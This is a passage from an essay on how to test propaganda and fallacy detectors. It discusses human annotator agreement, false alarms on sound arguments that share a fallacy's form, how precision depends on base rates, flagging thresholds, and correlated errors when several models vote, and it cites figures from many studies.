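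The studies don't support a general list of techniques that people find easy or hard to label. Doubt had the lowest agreement in the Llama articles but the highest of all 20 types in the Italian posts (0.71). Agreement on loaded language was among the higher scores in the Llama articles but among the lowest in the Italian posts (0.44). The two teams used different texts, units and statistics, so testers have to measure agreement on their own material.

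### Mistakes and legitimate differences

Annotators sometimes disagree only because one of them was careless, for example by missing a slogan they would have labeled if a colleague had pointed it out. Ramponi and colleagues designed their method to separate such slips from real differences. After each of five rounds, the two experts discussed every mismatch, fixed those caused by errors or lapses of attention, and left those where both could defend their labels.

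Discussion raised agreement between the experts in every round. But however much practice they had, gamma, the agreement score, stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 after discussion for finding spans and between 0.5 and 0.6 for labelling them. In the last round the experts were slower to accept each other's views, which Ramponi and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of the fallacies' nuances. Agreement was lowest for cherry-picking (0.34) and vagueness (0.37), probably because a judge has to guess what the writer left out or meant.

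Judges who read a text the same way can also disagree because a rule is unclear. The quoted-speech dispute in the Harwick item is an example, and adding one sentence to the instructions would settle it. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement both among people and between people and models. Their texts came from political science studies and the task wasn't to find manipulation, but clearer instructions should help with that task too.

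When a model flags something that the human labels don't, the flag may still be defensible. In *Council of LLMs*, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) sorted the reasons that models gave for such flags into three types. Some were defensible, such as marking "What could possibly go wrong at Norwich?" as doubt. Others stretched a definition, as when one model flagged a sentence as an appeal to authority because it introduced a man "as a firearms expert". The rest were plainly wrong, such as flagging a notice about free updates from a site called Freedom Outpost as loaded language because "freedom" has pleasant associations. Sharma and colleagues don't count the flags of each type, so their analysis can't show how far the scores understate the models' quality.

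*Fine-grained and Dense Annotation of Czech Propaganda Using Large Language Models* (Sabol and Horák, 2025) used news articles in which annotators had usually marked only one example of each propaganda technique. Two reviewers then checked the human-marked spans alongside new ones from two models. Across all techniques, they accepted 86% of the human spans, 83% of those from OpenAI's open model GPT OSS and 65% of those from DeepSeek R1, whose rate was lower partly because it garbled the output format. A test that treated the original marks as complete would have counted many of GPT OSS's accepted spans as false alarms.

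The result has two weak points. The reviewers could tell human spans from machine spans because the screen showed them in different colours. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal with one another, with kappas from 0.23 to 0.62 depending on the technique and model.

If two readings are both legitimate, a tester shouldn't treat only one as correct. Ramponi and colleagues score a model against each expert's labels separately and average the results. They also report a softer score that gives half credit for certain closely related labels. Their best model's F1 for finding and labelling spans was 33% under strict scoring and 37% under softer scoring, so confusion between those related labels explains only a small part of its errors.

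### Models against human labels

Jose and colleagues trained a small classifier for each of six techniques and compared its counts with those of their three annotators. The first two columns of figures below are kappas on the Llama articles. The last is the classifier's F1 on held-out sentences from the news corpus used to train it.

| Technique | Two people | Classifier and a person | F1 on the news corpus |
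|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loaded language | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.80 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.79 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 | 0.92 |
| Name-calling | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.84 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 | 0.78 |
| Doubt | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 | 0.76 |

The classifier agreed with people on loaded language about as well as people agreed with each other. For doubt, it had learned to flag mainly questions. Its agreement with people on doubt ranged from barely above chance to fair, and the team dropped the technique from its analysis.

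This was hard to predict from the F1 scores. Flag-waving had the highest F1 of the six, but the model's agreement with people on it was only moderate in the new articles. F1 and kappa measure different things, but the switch to new articles probably explains much of the gap. A vendor's score on a public dataset may be a poor guide to how well its model works on a customer's own texts.

A separate classifier labelled each whole article as propaganda or not, and its kappa with the three annotators was between 0.86 and 0.97. That is higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, but the comparison favours the classifier because the same three people had labelled 481 of the 844 articles used to build it.

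Early tests of general models looked much worse. In June 2024 Jose and Greenstadt reported an F1 of 0.16 for GPT-4, against 0.67 for a trained baseline, and their university announced the result as *Large Language Models fall short in detecting propaganda*. The gap is now mainly of historical interest, and the comparison was probably never fair. The baseline came from a SemEval task whose organisers supplied passages already marked as propaganda, so the systems only had to name the technique. Another trained model in the comparison also had to find the phrases, and it scored 0.14, slightly below GPT-4.

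Newer models have improved on that, but they still fall short of models trained for the task. Kmainasi and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a text contained any of the 23 techniques, and scored them by macro-F1. With instructions but no examples, GPT-5 scored 0.66 in English and 0.65 in Arabic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.67 and 0.51. Flipping a coin would give 0.47 and 0.50. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on the *ProBel* training texts, scored 0.74 and 0.76.

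Some of the smaller model's lead must come from learning the annotators' habits, which the general models had no chance to learn. Whether this makes it a better detector depends on the buyer wanting those habits. Even after fine-tuning, the models were weak at marking the exact words and naming the technique. The best F1 scores were 0.42 in Arabic and 0.26 in English.

Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) compared masked and causal language models on the SemEval articles in *Unmasking Propaganda*. Masked models learn by filling in missing words, and developers usually fine-tune them as classifiers. Causal models, which include those behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word. The best masked model, DeBERTa, had an F1 of 63.2%, almost the same as the 63.6% of the best causal model, Gemini Flash 2.5.

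Creanga and colleagues present both scores as improvements on the winner of the 2020 competition. But their models received whole articles and had to list the techniques that occurred anywhere in them, which is a different task from labelling marked passages. This task favours a model that names common techniques freely. Gemini's F1 was 94% for loaded language, 29% for the black-and-white fallacy and 18% for the label that includes bandwagon. Creanga and colleagues call Gemini's overall score of 63.6% a macro average, but the 14 technique scores they list for it average only 52%. The 63.6% matches the F1 calculated from Gemini's overall precision and recall, which gives common techniques more weight.

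The wording of the request also made a large difference. When Creanga and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to explain each label as well as list it, recall rose from 71% to 95% and precision fell from 54% to 37%. A score therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and changing either calls for a new test.

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Propaganda Detection Task* warns that the published SemEval labels may have been in models' training data, which would inflate the models' scores on those texts. A tester can avoid this problem by using articles published after the model's training ended, with labels that have never been online.

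Sharma and colleagues show most clearly what general models get wrong. They had each model look for techniques in 200 sentences from the news corpus, half of which humans had labeled as propaganda. The first three columns of figures below come from their results. The last column applies the same error rates to material in which only one sentence in ten should be flagged.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 1 in 10 deserves a flag |
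|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 91% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 45% | 19% |
| o3 | 64% | 96% | 55% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 90% | 39% | 20% |

The models miss little propaganda but flag far too much. In their false alarms, they most often named loaded language as the technique. GPT-4o flagged less readily on journalists' tweets, with a false-positive rate of 20% and a recall of 73%. A precision near 70% depends on half the test set being propaganda. On ordinary news, four in five flags could be wrong by the annotators' standard, though some of those would be defensible readings.

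Political scientists have found much closer agreement between models and people in their own field. Nakamura and colleagues took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published studies and gave 100 texts from each to 13 models and three doctoral students, who were the researchers themselves. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are newer than most of those in the propaganda tests above. This suggests some of the poor results on propaganda come from older models or vague definitions, but only a test on manipulation could confirm it.

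### People and models labelling together

Since people are slow and models flag too much, several teams have combined them. Sahitaj and colleagues had Llama 3.3 mark the suspicious spans in each tweet and suggest a technique for each span. Annotators saw these suggestions before choosing a label for the whole tweet. Alpha rose from 0.12 to 0.59, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41.

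The two rounds used different samples of tweets, and one annotator changed between them. The others had also had practice, which Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge may explain some of the time saved. But the main problem is that everyone saw the same suggestions, and three people who follow the same suggestion will agree whether or not it is right.

Sahitaj and colleagues tried to guard against this by hiding the model's label for the whole tweet, but the label was easy to guess. In tweets with at least three marked spans, it matched the visible label on the first span 77% of the time. The researchers report a kappa of 0.84 between the hidden label and the annotators' majority choice. For about a tenth of tweets, which had no majority, they used a randomly chosen model prediction in place of the human answer, so the kappa partly measures the model's agreement with itself.

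Stähelin and colleagues compare a score of 0.594 for technique labels with 0.309 for their own intent labels, but the 0.594 appears to come from annotators who had the model's help. Without help, the technique scheme reached only 0.12, so the comparison is poor evidence that people apply technique labels more consistently than intent labels.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared 410 annotators who worked with or without a model's suggestions on subjective labelling tasks other than detecting manipulation. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. The model's F1 score on some labels was up to 0.56 higher when it was graded against the assisted annotations rather than the unassisted ones. A company that has staff approve its model's flags and then reports how often they approved makes the same mistake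 of grading a model against judgments it influenced.

Sharma and colleagues reversed the order, so that people labelled first and the model made the final decision. On the journalists' tweets, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.76 alone and 0.84 when given labels from two human annotators. With labels from one human annotator and GPT-4.1, its F1 was 0.79.

The gain is real but hard to interpret. A third person set the test's correct answers by settling the final labels from the same two annotators' work, so GPT-4o was given much of what those answers were based on. Sharma and colleagues don't report how often each annotator's labels alone matched the final ones, which would settle whether the model helped. If one annotator's labels matched 84% of the time, the model would have added nothing.

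A safer way to use both human judges and a model is to have people label a random sample without the model's help, keep that sample for testing, and let the model help label the rest.

### Designing a test

Three judges is a sensible minimum, because when there are only two and they disagree, the tester can't tell which one is the outlier. The judges should label alone, without seeing the model's output, and the tester should publish how closely they agreed before any discussion. People who built the tool, or whose labels trained it, shouldn't be judges.

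A good model can look bad when it is checked against judges with little training. Nakamura and colleagues also hired 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the trained coders much less than the models did. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, models matched a senior researcher's labels better than trainee linguists did, though agreement was moderate at best. Judges' training therefore matters, but experts who trained together may share a reading that the tool's readers would reject, so a public tool should have some judges from outside the field.

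**Sample size.** The number of flags the judges check matters more than the number of passages they read. If they approve 80 out of 100 flags, the 95% margin of error on precision is about 8 percentage points. With 400 flags at the same approval rate, it is about 4. Kappa is even less stable when flags are rare. In the opening example, if one judge changed one verdict so that the two judges agreed on three flags instead of two, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42.

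Recall takes a lot of work to measure, because the missed passages lie among thousands of unflagged ones. Sampling the flagged and unflagged text separately helps. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 20,000 sentences. Judges check 200 of the flagged sentences and approve 140, which suggests that about 700 of the 1,000 flags are right. They also check 500 of the 19,000 unflagged sentences and find ten that deserved a flag, which suggests about 380 misses overall. Estimated recall is 700 out of 1,080, or 65%. But because the judges found only ten misses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%. Checking more unflagged sentences would narrow that range more than checking more flagged ones.

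The test should score the same unit of text that readers will see, so a tool that underlines phrases needs a phrase-level score, even if it is lower. With the same Italian posts and the same two experts, the best F1 that Ramponi and colleagues obtained was 77% for naming the three broad groups of fallacy in a post, and 33% for finding and labelling the exact words. Jose and colleagues raised their classifiers' F1 from 0.30 to 0.82 by switching from phrases to sentences.

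A buyer can learn more from precision and recall for each technique than from one overall F1, which can be high because the model labels a common technique well, even if its label for another is useless. For agreement, a tester should report kappa or alpha with the full table of counts. AC1 is a reasonable addition, but a high AC1 is not enough evidence of reliability by itself when flags are rare.

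The most useful comparison tests the model the same way as each human judge. With three judges, the tester scores the first against the second and third separately and averages the results, then scores the model against the same two. Repeating this for each judge gives a human score and a model score that can be compared directly. If the judges average an F1 of 0.45 and the model gets 0.43, it is doing about as well as another judge would, and more training is unlikely to help until someone clarifies the definitions. A model at 0.43 isn't ready for readers if the judges average 0.80.

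## Measuring false alarms on sound arguments

A model can agree with human judges on a test set and still raise too many false alarms in use, because its measured false-positive rate depends on which harmless texts the set contains. Jose and colleagues ran one propaganda detector on articles that three language models had written without propaganda. It flagged none of GPT-4o's articles, 14.4% of Llama 3.1's and 24.5% of Mistral 3's. GPT-4o's articles used 1.2 rhetorical techniques on average. Llama's flagged articles averaged 2.6, and its unflagged ones 2.2.

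Articles with little rhetoric are an easy test for false alarms. Honest writers, like manipulative ones, warn people, criticise them, cite experts and point out when only two options remain. If a vendor's test set contains few honest texts that do these things, the vendor can report a low false-positive rate for a tool that flags most of them. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) found this problem in the standard tests for fallacy detectors.

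### Argument schemes and critical questions

The study draws on the philosopher Douglas Walton, who catalogued more than sixty argument schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning such as relying on an expert or generalising from a sample. Each scheme has critical questions, which are the checks an argument of that pattern must pass. A fallacy follows the pattern but fails one of the checks.

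Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), the guide to a competition for research teams, includes a Reddit comment that concludes the Honda brand is overrated because a friend's Civic died at 80,000 miles and the writer's CR-V lost its transmission twice. The critical question is whether the sample is large and representative enough, and two cars are not. Someone who reached the same conclusion from a breakdown survey of 20,000 owners would be using the same scheme soundly. "Sound" here means that a reasonable reader would accept the argument, not that its conclusion must be true.

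A fallacy detector has to decide whether an argument commits a fallacy and, if so, name it. It can name the fallacy just by recognising the argument's scheme. To find out whether it also judges the reasoning, testers have to include sound arguments that use the same schemes as the fallacies.

Singh and colleagues looked for such arguments in four public benchmarks that each put everything that isn't a fallacy into a single class, called "valid" or "none". Two annotators read 183 texts from these classes and found three such arguments. Many of the other texts were fragments, questions or off-topic remarks, which made up between 3% and 65% of the sample depending on the benchmark. The rest were arguments that followed none of the schemes behind the benchmark's fallacies. A model can label both kinds of text as non-fallacious without judging whether any reasoning is good.

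### Sound arguments in the form of fallacies

Singh and colleagues therefore generated the missing arguments, working mainly from CoCoLoFa, a collection of comments on news articles with eight fallacy labels, including appeal to authority, false dilemma, slippery slope and hasty generalisation. For each fallacious comment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a new argument for the same conclusion, at a similar length and in the same casual style. The new argument had to use the same scheme but pass the critical question. They instructed Gemini to cite a relevant expert instead of an unqualified one for an appeal to authority, and to supply an adequate sample, not merely soften the conclusion, for a hasty generalisation.

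Gemini wrote each argument from scratch, so a classifier couldn't flag it just for sharing phrases with a known fallacy. DeepSeek, a model from another company, then checked the drafts. It rejected 128, nearly all because they no longer followed the scheme, and the remaining 655 are the matched arguments.

A classifier might still flag the matched arguments because they read like machine prose. As a control, Gemini wrote a second argument on each topic using one of the other seven schemes. If a classifier were reacting only to machine prose, it should give the original fallacy's name to the matched arguments no more often than to the controls.

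The main classifier was ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on CoCoLoFa. It flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own "none" comments and 58.9% of the matched arguments. For RoBERTa, an older model with the same training, the rates were 19.7% and about 70%. When the team trained ModernBERT on Reddit comments and tested it on Reddit topics, the rates were 5.7% and 62.0%, so unfamiliar material is an unlikely explanation for the gap. On the controls, the ModernBERT trained on CoCoLoFa predicted the scheme the text actually used 85.9% of the time and the original fallacy 0.4% of the time.

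The control is weaker than Singh and colleagues suggest. They describe the two sets as identical except for the scheme, but for the controls they also told Gemini to make the new scheme recognisable and let it change the conclusion. DeepSeek didn't check whether the controls passed their critical questions, and a human panel later confirmed only 77.5% of a sample of 40 as sound. ModernBERT flagged 93.5% of the controls, perhaps partly because Gemini had made their schemes so obvious.

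Singh and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise schemes but not whether an argument uses them correctly. I would put it more weakly, because a classifier that could not judge correctness at all would flag sound arguments as often as fallacies.

ModernBERT's overall accuracy and pattern of errors imply that it flags roughly 85% of CoCoLoFa's fallacies and 59% of the matched sound arguments. It can therefore distinguish them to some extent, but not nearly well enough for a public tool.

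### The human check

The 58.9% would be misleading if many of the matched arguments were really fallacies. Three undergraduate volunteers, none of them co-authors, judged 72 of these arguments without seeing the classifier's verdicts. They saw each argument with its scheme and critical question and marked it valid, invalid or borderline, and the majority judgment was used. The team also planted eight known fallacies. Two volunteers caught seven of them and the third caught six. Agreement among the volunteers, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.69.

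The volunteers confirmed 67 of the 72 arguments. The five they did not confirm were all appeals to authority or generalisations from a sample, where a reader has to decide how much expertise or evidence is enough.

ModernBERT flagged 30 of the 53 confirmed arguments from CoCoLoFa topics, a false-positive rate of 56.6%, compared with 16.6% on the benchmark's own "none" comments. With only 53 arguments, the 95% interval is wide, from 43.4% to 69.8%, but even its lower end is more than twice the benchmark figure. The Reddit result was similar, at 8 out of 14, but that sample is too small to add much.

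The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for differences between Gemini's arguments and the ones people write. Singh and colleagues searched the benchmarks for natural examples and found 13 that annotators confirmed. The classifier flagged seven of them (54%, with an interval from 29% to 77%). It also flagged 21 of 110 arguments that used none of the eight schemes.

Touché provides a larger set of real arguments. Its organisers chose sound Reddit arguments that each resembled a particular fallacy, and Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa-trained classifier on 473 of them. The classifier flagged 26.2%, compared with 42.9% of the matched arguments on Reddit topics and 16.3% of ordinary Reddit negatives. Singh and colleagues infer that resembling a fallacy is a weaker test than sharing its scheme and passing its critical question. Alternatively, people may signal their schemes less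 plainly than Gemini does, in which case 56.6% is too high for real comments. Singh and colleagues warn against using their rates on generated text to predict how a working product would perform.

### Results for large models

In August 2026 the team tested three large models on the CoCoLoFa texts, giving them instructions but no examples and turning off step-by-step reasoning. In one prompt, the team told the model to choose among the eight fallacy names and "none". In the other, the team asked only whether the argument contained a logical fallacy, yes or no.

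| Model | "None" comments flagged, choosing a name | Matched arguments flagged, choosing a name | Matched minus "none", yes or no |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 points |

When the models had to choose a name, both Claude models flagged the matched arguments about 13 points more often than the ordinary comments, while Qwen flagged the two at almost the same rate. When asked the yes-or-no question, all three models flagged the matched arguments less often than the ordinary comments.

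Singh and colleagues suggest that ordinary comments rarely fit any of the eight names, so a model that has to choose one usually leaves them unflagged. A yes-or-no question removes this barrier to flagging them. The reversal may therefore come from more flags on ordinary comments rather than from better judgement of the sound ones.

The evidence therefore supports the study's main claim much better for small trained classifiers than for large models. Sonnet 5 still flagged more than a third of the matched arguments when it had to choose a name. Stronger models, or the same models with reasoning turned on, might do better.

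### From false-positive rate to precision

Precision depends on the base rate (b), meaning the share of arguments that are fallacious, as well as on recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f):

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a tool with 85% recall checks 1,000 arguments, 100 of which are fallacious. It correctly flags 85 of the fallacious ones. At a false-positive rate of 16.6%, it also flags 149 of the 900 sound arguments, so its precision is about 36%. At a false-positive rate of 56.6%, it flags 509 sound arguments, and its precision falls to about 14%, not far above the 10% it would get by flagging everything.

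The higher rate applies only to sound arguments that share a fallacy's form. Most collections contain a mixture:

| Sound arguments that share a fallacy's form | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85 | 149 | 36% |
| One in ten | 85 | 185 | 31% |
| Half | 85 | 329 | 21% |
| All | 85 | 509 | 14% |

News comments are probably near the top of this table, because the annotators found so few matched arguments. Public health advice might be much lower, because its writers constantly cite experts and warn of consequences.

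It is also easy to overestimate the base rate from research collections. Piskorski and colleagues chose their sources to get mostly polarised articles rich in persuasion techniques. That is a sensible way to find examples, but a tool's precision will be higher on such articles than on ordinary news.

### Building a test set for propaganda techniques

The same method works for propaganda techniques, but the tester first has to decide what counts as a false alarm. Like the Commission's handbook, *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) classifies some appeals to genuine experts as a propaganda technique, so flagging such an appeal can be correct under that definition. But if a tool presents its flags as signs of manipulation, the tester should count flags on fair uses of a technique as false alarms.

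Each fair text needs an unfair counterpart, because a model that flagged nothing would otherwise get a perfect score. These invented pairs cover the cases most likely to cause trouble:

| Kind of text | Fair version | Unfair version |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful warning | "The river will reach your house by nine tonight," when the forecast supports it | The same words when the forecast keeps the river within its banks |
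| Justified criticism | "The article blames library closures for falling scores, but the report it cites names no cause" | "The reporter has never written an honest word" |
| Real two-way choice | "Without a budget by Friday, the town cannot pay its staff," when the law allows no extension | The same words when the council can extend the deadline |
| Quoted speech | A reporter quotes the mayor calling a vote "a betrayal of every child" | An editorial makes the same charge as its own, without evidence |
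| Satire | A spoof in which the council replaces the library with a statue of itself reading | A hoax that presents the statue as a real decision |

Both versions of the warning have the same wording, as do both versions of the two-way choice. Only the facts differ, so a tool that sees only the text has to give both versions the same verdict. The tester should run these pairs once with the text alone and once with the forecast or the law attached. If the verdicts don't change when the facts are available, the tool is reacting to the frightening or stark wording. *MAFALDA* (2023), one of the four benchmarks that Singh and colleagues examined, identifies a related problem, sound arguments accompanied by emotion, as the main difficulty in detecting fallacies.

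The best evidence on how models handle quoted speech comes from work on misinformation and hate speech, not manipulation. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on replies that repeated a false or hateful statement to reject it. GPT-4 treated the repeated words as the writer's own in 23.4% of the replies to misinformation, and in a separate test classed 10.2% of those replies as misinformation. Across both topics, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had mistaken a quotation for an assertion, and 4.5% of the others. Explaining the difference between quoting and asserting in the prompt reduced the errors. Newer models may make fewer of them, but Sahitaj and colleagues describe the same difficulty in propaganda research, where a text that criticises a narrative can share much of its wording.

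Exempting all quotations would go too far, because a writer can persuade by choosing whom to quote. The handbook by Piskorski and colleagues counts an article as opinion if it only reports an interview with one politician, but as reporting if it presents many people's views without adding the author's own. A test set should include both one-sided quotation and fair reporting.

**Satire.** Piskorski and colleagues define a satirical article as factually incorrect but meant to ridicule, not deceive. In one of their examples, an Amazon worker emerges from a holiday overtime shift to find that 3,000 years have passed. A model that labels this as exaggeration correctly identifies the technique, but the flag is useless to anyone who gets the joke. Piskorski and colleagues don't class an article as satire if only one sentence is satirical, so the test should also include serious articles that contain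 isolated jokes.

Real texts from the places where the tool will run are the best test material. Generated texts can fill the gaps, but a model that knows the right labels shouldn't rewrite them to make the answers clearer. In its guidance for participants, Touché (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the competition's texts this way, producing an "enhanced" version that made any fallacy more explicit. In its published results, a simple method based on word frequencies reached a macro-F1 of 0.875 on the enhanced texts, while the best system reached only 0.807 on the unenhanced texts.

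Once independent judges have confirmed that the texts are fair, the tester should report a separate false-positive rate for each kind of text. A single average could hide the fact that a tool handles satire well but flags every flood warning, or that its false alarms fall mostly on one political side. Testing about 200 confirmed texts of each kind would reduce the margin of error to 7 percentage points, from the 13 points that Singh and colleagues had with 53 texts. A tool that raises no false alarms on 50 texts could still have an actual false-positive rate of about 6%.

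### Weighing false alarms against misses

The Touché results show how many more false alarms a developer may have to accept to catch more fallacies. Each system below judged both real fallacies and sound arguments that resembled them. The first two columns of figures come from the competition, and the others apply those rates to 1,000 arguments, 100 of them fallacious.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Fallacies missed | False alarms | Precision |
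|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| st1-base | 63.5% | 12.7% | 37 | 114 | 36% |
| llm-court-01 | 78.3% | 16.9% | 22 | 152 | 34% |
| Team "ooooooo", base | 92.2% | 55.1% | 8 | 496 | 16% |
| Organisers' baseline | 77.4% | 77.1% | 23 | 694 | 10% |

llm-court-01, which had the best overall score, catches about 15 more fallacies than st1-base but raises 38 more false alarms, or between two and three for each extra catch. The "ooooooo" system catches another 14 fallacies but adds 344 false alarms, about 25 for each. Choosing it over llm-court-01 makes sense only if missing a fallacy is at least 25 times as bad as flagging a sound argument.

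These are different systems, but a developer faces the same choice when setting the threshold of a single one. If p is the probability that a passage deserves a flag, leaving it alone has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore the better choice when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

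The threshold for flagging a text should be 80% if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, and 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. These thresholds are right only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities. A developer should check that they are accurate for fair warnings and sound appeals to experts as well as for ordinary text.

For a tool that flags public articles, false alarms usually matter more than misses. They are unfair to the writer and lead readers to distrust good reasons or ignore the flags. A miss mostly leaves readers no worse off than they would be without the tool, unless they take the absence of a flag as approval. For an analyst who uses a model to choose which of 10,000 posts to read, a false alarm wastes a minute, but a missed post may never be read. The harm also depends on the technique. Wrongly flagging a slogan as loaded language is a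 nuisance, but wrongly flagging an evacuation notice as an appeal to fear could put someone in danger.

A higher threshold improves precision only when the model gives sound arguments lower scores than fallacies. The organisers' baseline in the Touché results flagged 77.4% of the fallacies and 77.1% of the sound arguments, so it barely distinguished them. If its scores separate them no better than its verdicts do, a stricter threshold would remove correct flags and false alarms at about the same rate, and precision would stay at about 10%.

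## Comparing models with one another

A developer might run three models and show only the flags that all of them raise, instead of adjusting one model's threshold. That triples the cost, and the benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If all three treat frightening words as manipulation, they will all flag the Harwick flood warning, and readers will still see the false alarm.

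Few researchers have measured how much models agree with one another on propaganda or fallacies. Most score each model against human labels, but two models with the same F1 can flag different passages. Creanga and colleagues found large gaps between models on the same technique. On loaded language, for example, Claude Sonnet scored 0.89 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.49. They suggest combining models because the models have different strengths. But a gap like that could also mean that one model is better, in which case adding the weaker one would make the results worse.

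The closest evidence comes from work on persuasion. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 labelled the persuasion strategies in the same texts with a kappa of 0.82. On a sample of 100 items, two of the researchers reached 0.66 with each other, and GPT-5.1 reached 0.57 with one of them and 0.74 with the other. The two models may have applied the definitions more consistently than people did, or they may share habits that people lack, and their agreement can't show which explanation is right. Agreement between models also depends heavily on the question. When eight models judged whether a message would change someone's belief, kappa between pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.55.

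### Easy texts and detailed rules

The best evidence on what affects agreement between models comes from content moderation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, along with Bluesky's policy, which covers sexual content, violence, self-harm, intolerance, rudeness and threats, but not manipulation.

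Agreement was very high on 1,000 random posts, mainly because human annotators judged only 2.7% of them harmful. The precision and recall figures imply that GPT-5.6 flagged about 50 of these posts and Gemini 3.5 about 33. Even if the two models had flagged no posts in common, they would have agreed on about 917 of the 1,000.

The models agreed least on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Even on these posts, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the pair that agreed most overall, had an AC1 of 0.78. Many of their disagreements were over the category, such as whether a post was "sexual" or "porn", but in others one model called a post rude and the other called it harmless.

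Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy the models saw. Adding specific rules about what each label covers and excludes raised agreement for most pairs of models. Adding the reasons behind the policy made little difference, and sometimes lowered agreement slightly on borderline posts. Some of the gain from the rules may come from the models flagging less. The rules roughly halved the number of flags, and models that flag fewer posts agree more often because they leave more of the same posts unflagged. But the models' F1 against human labels also rose, by up to 25%, so the rules did improve the verdicts.

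Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer instructions for one political science task, which raised agreement among their three human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the same instructions, but two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. A specific rule on quoted speech should therefore help a flagging model more than a paragraph on why manipulation is harmful, provided the model is capable enough to follow it.

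Without a shared policy, the verdict can depend on which system is used. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes ran the same hate-speech sentences through seven systems, including general models and dedicated moderation services, and got inconsistent results. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that the systems were more consistent on sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about education or class. A newspaper that switched suppliers could likewise see its manipulation flags change even if no one there had changed a definition.

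### Models that agree with one another but not with experts

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared how 12 models and a group of experts judged replies to hate speech, a different task from flagging manipulation. In one version, each model saw two replies to the same hateful message and chose the more coherent one or declared a tie. OLMo 2 32B agreed with Llama 3.3 70B at a kappa of 0.76, but with the experts at only 0.21.

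That was the most closely matched pair. Across the four qualities, OLMo's kappa averaged 0.39 with the 11 other models and 0.11 with the experts. The gap was smaller when models scored one reply at a time, with averages of 0.12 and 0.06, partly because several models gave every reply the same score.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the experts scored each reply separately. Alali and colleagues derived the experts' preferences from these scores, counting equal scores as a tie. About 95% of the coherence scores were 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, so half of the pairs came out as ties. If two models detected the same real difference between two replies that had both scored 2, their answers would match, but both would be counted as wrong.

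This can't explain the results for whether a reply was fit to post without editing. When models scored single replies on this, OLMo's agreement with Qwen 2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.63, while its agreement with the experts stayed near zero. The two models seem to have scored replies by a similar standard that the experts did not use.

These were mostly 2024 models, and the gap doesn't appear in every task. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* that seven models agreed with Bluesky's moderators about rudeness on 84% to 91% of posts. Pairs of human judges agreed on 83% to 92%. A vendor that cites agreement between models as evidence of accuracy therefore needs to show how closely those models match people on the same texts.

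### Shared errors and majority votes

Suppose three models each give the wrong verdict on 20% of passages, and a tool follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. If the models are wrong on exactly the same passages, the vote changes nothing:

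| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority is wrong | 10.4% | 20% |
| All three agree | 52% | 100% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 1.5% | 20% |

A majority vote can be less accurate than any of the models voting. If three models are each wrong on 20% of passages, and exactly two of them make each error, the majority is wrong on 30% of passages.

Real models fall between independent and identical errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured where, using a task in which models chose the better of two chatbot answers. They calculated the correlation between models' errors, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, and converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

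effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

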